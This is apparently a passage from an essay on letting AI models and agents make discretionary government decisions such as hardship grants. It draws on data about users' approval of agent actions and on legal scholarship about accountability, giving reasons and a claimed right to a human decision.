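To tell whether users approve actions out of trust or habit, a developer would need to compare the approval rate for each type of action with how often that type later caused harm. If users approve 99% of file edits but 80% of deletions, and deletions go wrong more often, their approvals reflect the risk. It would also help to know whether users become more careful after a bad result, whether they spend longer on requests with higher stakes, and whether those who automatically approve everything check the finished work. Developers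 could get the most direct answer by placing harmless test requests in real projects, with the users' consent.

A benefit office could test officials who confirm a computer's recommendations in the same way. It could add a few files with recommendations it knew to be wrong, count how many the officials caught, and correct the rest before sending any letters. The result would be better evidence of "meaningful human involvement", the test in British data protection law, than a signature on each file.

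Anthropic concludes from its own data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action and should instead look at whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The experiment supports the objection to universal approval, which also suits a company that sells agents. But being able to intervene is a weaker safeguard outside programming. A developer can run the code and see that the invoice dates are wrong, but an official watching 500 benefit decisions can't tell from the screen which ones are based on a misreading of someone's circumstances. Anthropic points out that in some fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

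### When software can apply a vague term

The models that review agents' actions already apply standards that nobody has managed to turn into complete rules. They have to judge whether a user's words authorise an action, or whether a document is confidential in its context. They make mistakes, as do the people they replace. If AI can handle vague terms and unusual facts, anyone who wants an official to decide who is in hardship needs a reason other than the difficulty of writing rules.

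Governments have so far partly avoided the question of what AI agents need approval to do. Finnish Customs and Canada's visa department rely on written rules and decision trees, and British civil servants tried Copilot on office work rather than on decisions about the public. Finland is still studying what would be required for AI to make official decisions.

Laws vary more than practice does on whether machines may exercise discretion. Germany's general rule leaves discretion to officials. Spain's statute on automated administration doesn't mention discretion, and Covilla (2024) infers from this in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* that machines may exercise it. A non-binding Spanish charter of digital rights says that a statute must specifically authorise this first. Estonia considered a draft that would have let expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules,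 make discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have listed the software's options.

### The case for giving AI some discretion

Covilla imagines a town whose health authority must inspect fruit sellers. If an inspector finds rotten fruit, the authority may close the shop, fine the seller or publish the fact in the local newspaper. Officials use judgement to decide what counts as rotten and which measure to take. Covilla would allow AI where discretion rests on correlations and predictions, such as in choosing which areas to inspect. By the same reasoning, a model that had learned from thousands of inspections might be better than an official at predicting which measure would stop a seller from reoffending.

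Consistency is the easiest benefit to measure. Suppose two officials handle similar hardship claims, and one grants 70% while the other grants 40%. If the stricter official's approvals are all ones the other would also make, the outcome for 30 in every 100 applicants depends on which official handles their claim. Using a single model could remove that difference if the model treats two descriptions of the same circumstances alike. The agency would have to test this, because a language model can respond to wording as well as to facts. The drawback of consistency is that a model's mistake, like a system designer's, affects every applicant.

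A hardship grant that arrives after six weeks may come too late to prevent an eviction. A somewhat less accurate decision on the first day could do more good if a person corrects the errors quickly. This is a reason to let software approve applications, but a weaker reason to let it refuse them, since a fast refusal helps an applicant only by allowing an earlier appeal.

Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) makes the more ambitious argument that automating the work of front-line officials promotes freedom and equality (summarised in Mökander and Schroeder's *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, 2024). Sparks and Jayaram reason that an applicant who depends on an official's discretion is subject to that official's will, which may be arbitrary, and stands below the official in a hierarchy. Because automation removes this dependence,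 they conclude that people should support rule by automation for the same reasons they support the rule of law.

The case of the Dutch official who thought that students with cars could afford their own education supports this view, because software that has no data about the car can't base a decision on it. But the argument works best for software that applies published rules, because the applicant can then read the rule and predict the result. If a language model decides what counts as hardship, the applicant no longer depends on a caseworker's mood, but the discretion passes to a few people the applicant will never meet, who choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to replace it.

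Defenders could reply that those few people are easier to supervise than thousands of caseworkers, because their instructions are in one place where a court or a parliament can read them. Mökander and Schroeder see a similar benefit in using AI to shape policy, because a government must state its aims before it can use AI to pursue them, and the public can then debate those aims. A council that had to specify how a model should weigh a family's debts against its savings would have to publish choices that its caseworkers now make in private.

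### Ends that nobody has ranked

Mökander and Schroeder nevertheless have doubts about such machines, even if the machines make no mistakes. They draw on the German sociologist Max Weber, who saw modern government as a long process of replacing tradition and personal rule with calculation. This process brings equal treatment and efficiency, but Weber feared an "iron cage" of structures that leave little room for individual freedom. Better testing can reduce the harms that arise when AI systems fail, but it won't remove those that arise because the systems work "too well" as instruments of calculation.

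To show the difference, they imagine a state that uses AI to adjust its taxes until economic inequality falls. They think this could be done, but that pursuing one aim so effectively crowds out competing political values. Taxpayers may also stop seeing their payments as an obligation to one another and start seeing themselves as things to be adjusted. They think a state can use science to pursue its goals, but not to decide what those goals should be.

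Officials often have discretion because a legislature did not rank its goals. A statute may require a housing officer to consider both the safety of a building and the hardship of moving a family, without specifying how much risk justifies how much hardship. A model can produce an answer, even a sensible one, but it then sets one tradeoff between safety and hardship for everyone. An officer who decides a single case after visiting the family doesn't do this, though a hundred officers deciding privately also set an average tradeoff without anybody noticing.

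### Someone to answer for the decision

The most common objection to automating discretionary decisions is that nobody is accountable for the result. An official can explain a refusal to a superior or a court and can lose their job over it, whereas an agency that replaces a model does not punish the model by doing so.

Finland makes named people legally responsible for each automated procedure. This works well when they can read the rules and check that they are lawful. It works less well for a model that interprets vague terms, because the responsible official can test it on samples but cannot know in advance how it will handle a particular family's case. The family wants someone to answer for what happened to them, but the official answers only for the care that went into the system.

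Covilla proposes adapting the duties that already limit discretion. European administrative law requires an authority to base a decision on sufficient and relevant information and to hear the person concerned. It must also give reasons, so that people can understand why it chose one lawful option over another and can challenge the choice. How strictly these duties apply to AI would depend on the effect on the individual. Courts would also examine how the agency developed the algorithm.

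Covilla would still have courts respect a discretionary decision unless it contains a manifest error. Courts defer to officials partly because officials have experience and know the context. A model may have neither in the relevant sense, or an agency may be unable to prove that it does. It would make more sense for a court to defer to an AI system only as far as the agency can show that the system performs well on cases like the one in dispute.

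### Reasons that a person can contest

The reasons a language model writes for a refusal may not be what caused it, but the same is true of officials. A caseworker who dislikes an applicant can write a refusal that gives only proper reasons, and a court that reviews the letter will not detect the dislike.

A model is easier to challenge than an official in one respect. A court could have an expert run the same file again with one fact changed, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood. If the refusal became an approval, the applicant would have evidence that cross-examining an official could not provide. The agency would have to keep the exact version of the model and its instructions, and pay for the test when the applicant can't. Otherwise, the applicant would have no practical way to show that a fluent refusal letter is wrong.

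Contesting a decision also means persuading somebody. An applicant may dispute none of the facts in the file but argue that the authority has misunderstood what hardship is, because caring for a dying parent leaves no time to earn. A model can take that argument into account in one case, but an official who finds it convincing can also tell colleagues, change the office's practice or ask the ministry to amend the guidance. A system could offer something similar if people regularly read applicants' arguments, but this would reduce the saving from automation.

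### A judge who could stand in one's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines made better decisions. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A judge who sends someone to prison could, in principle, be put on trial one day, and knowing this affects what judging means. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its children, so it cannot exchange roles with the people it judges.

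Critics can reply that the exchange is often fictional, since a well-paid official with a permanent post is unlikely ever to apply for a hardship grant. Lipsky's caseworkers sorted people into categories because they had too many files, and sharing the applicants' humanity didn't give them more time. But the argument concerns citizens' equal standing more than sympathy. Even an official who will never need the grant lives under the same law and can be the person waiting in another office.

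The argument for having a person decide is strongest for prison sentences and for taking a child from its parents, where one citizen condemns or overrides another, and it is weak for parking permits. For a hardship grant, it seems to matter more when the answer is no, because few people who receive the money would mind that no fellow citizen had judged them worthy of it.

### The claimed right to a human decision

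Some people conclude from these objections that everyone has a legal right to a human decision. The EU's restriction on solely automated decisions comes closest to such a right, though it has wide exceptions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part in decisions and being given reasons for them. He concluded that none supports a general right, and instead proposed an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

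Huq's proposal suits decisions that rest on predictions. If a model gives each of a group of tenants a 20% chance of falling behind on rent, a court can check whether about one in five did. But nothing that happens later can show whether a family's situation was hardship, or whether closing the fruit shop was fairer than a fine. An agency can compare the model with experienced officials, but this measures agreement with them and misses whatever they miss. So calibration is a weak substitute for a human decision when discretion involves values, and these are the decisions the new models have made it possible to automate.

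The approval data also complicate the case for a right to a human decision, because an applicant gains very little if a person just glances at the software's proposal and confirms it. The right would have to specify the reviewer's duties and powers, such as reading the applicant's own account before seeing the software's recommendation and being able to depart from it. An agency could then publish how often these reviews change the result and how often reviewers catch errors it has planted. Reviewing every application this way would cancel most of the gain in speed. Limiting these reviews to refusals and to anyone who asks would preserve more of that gain and use officials where the arguments for human judgement are strongest.
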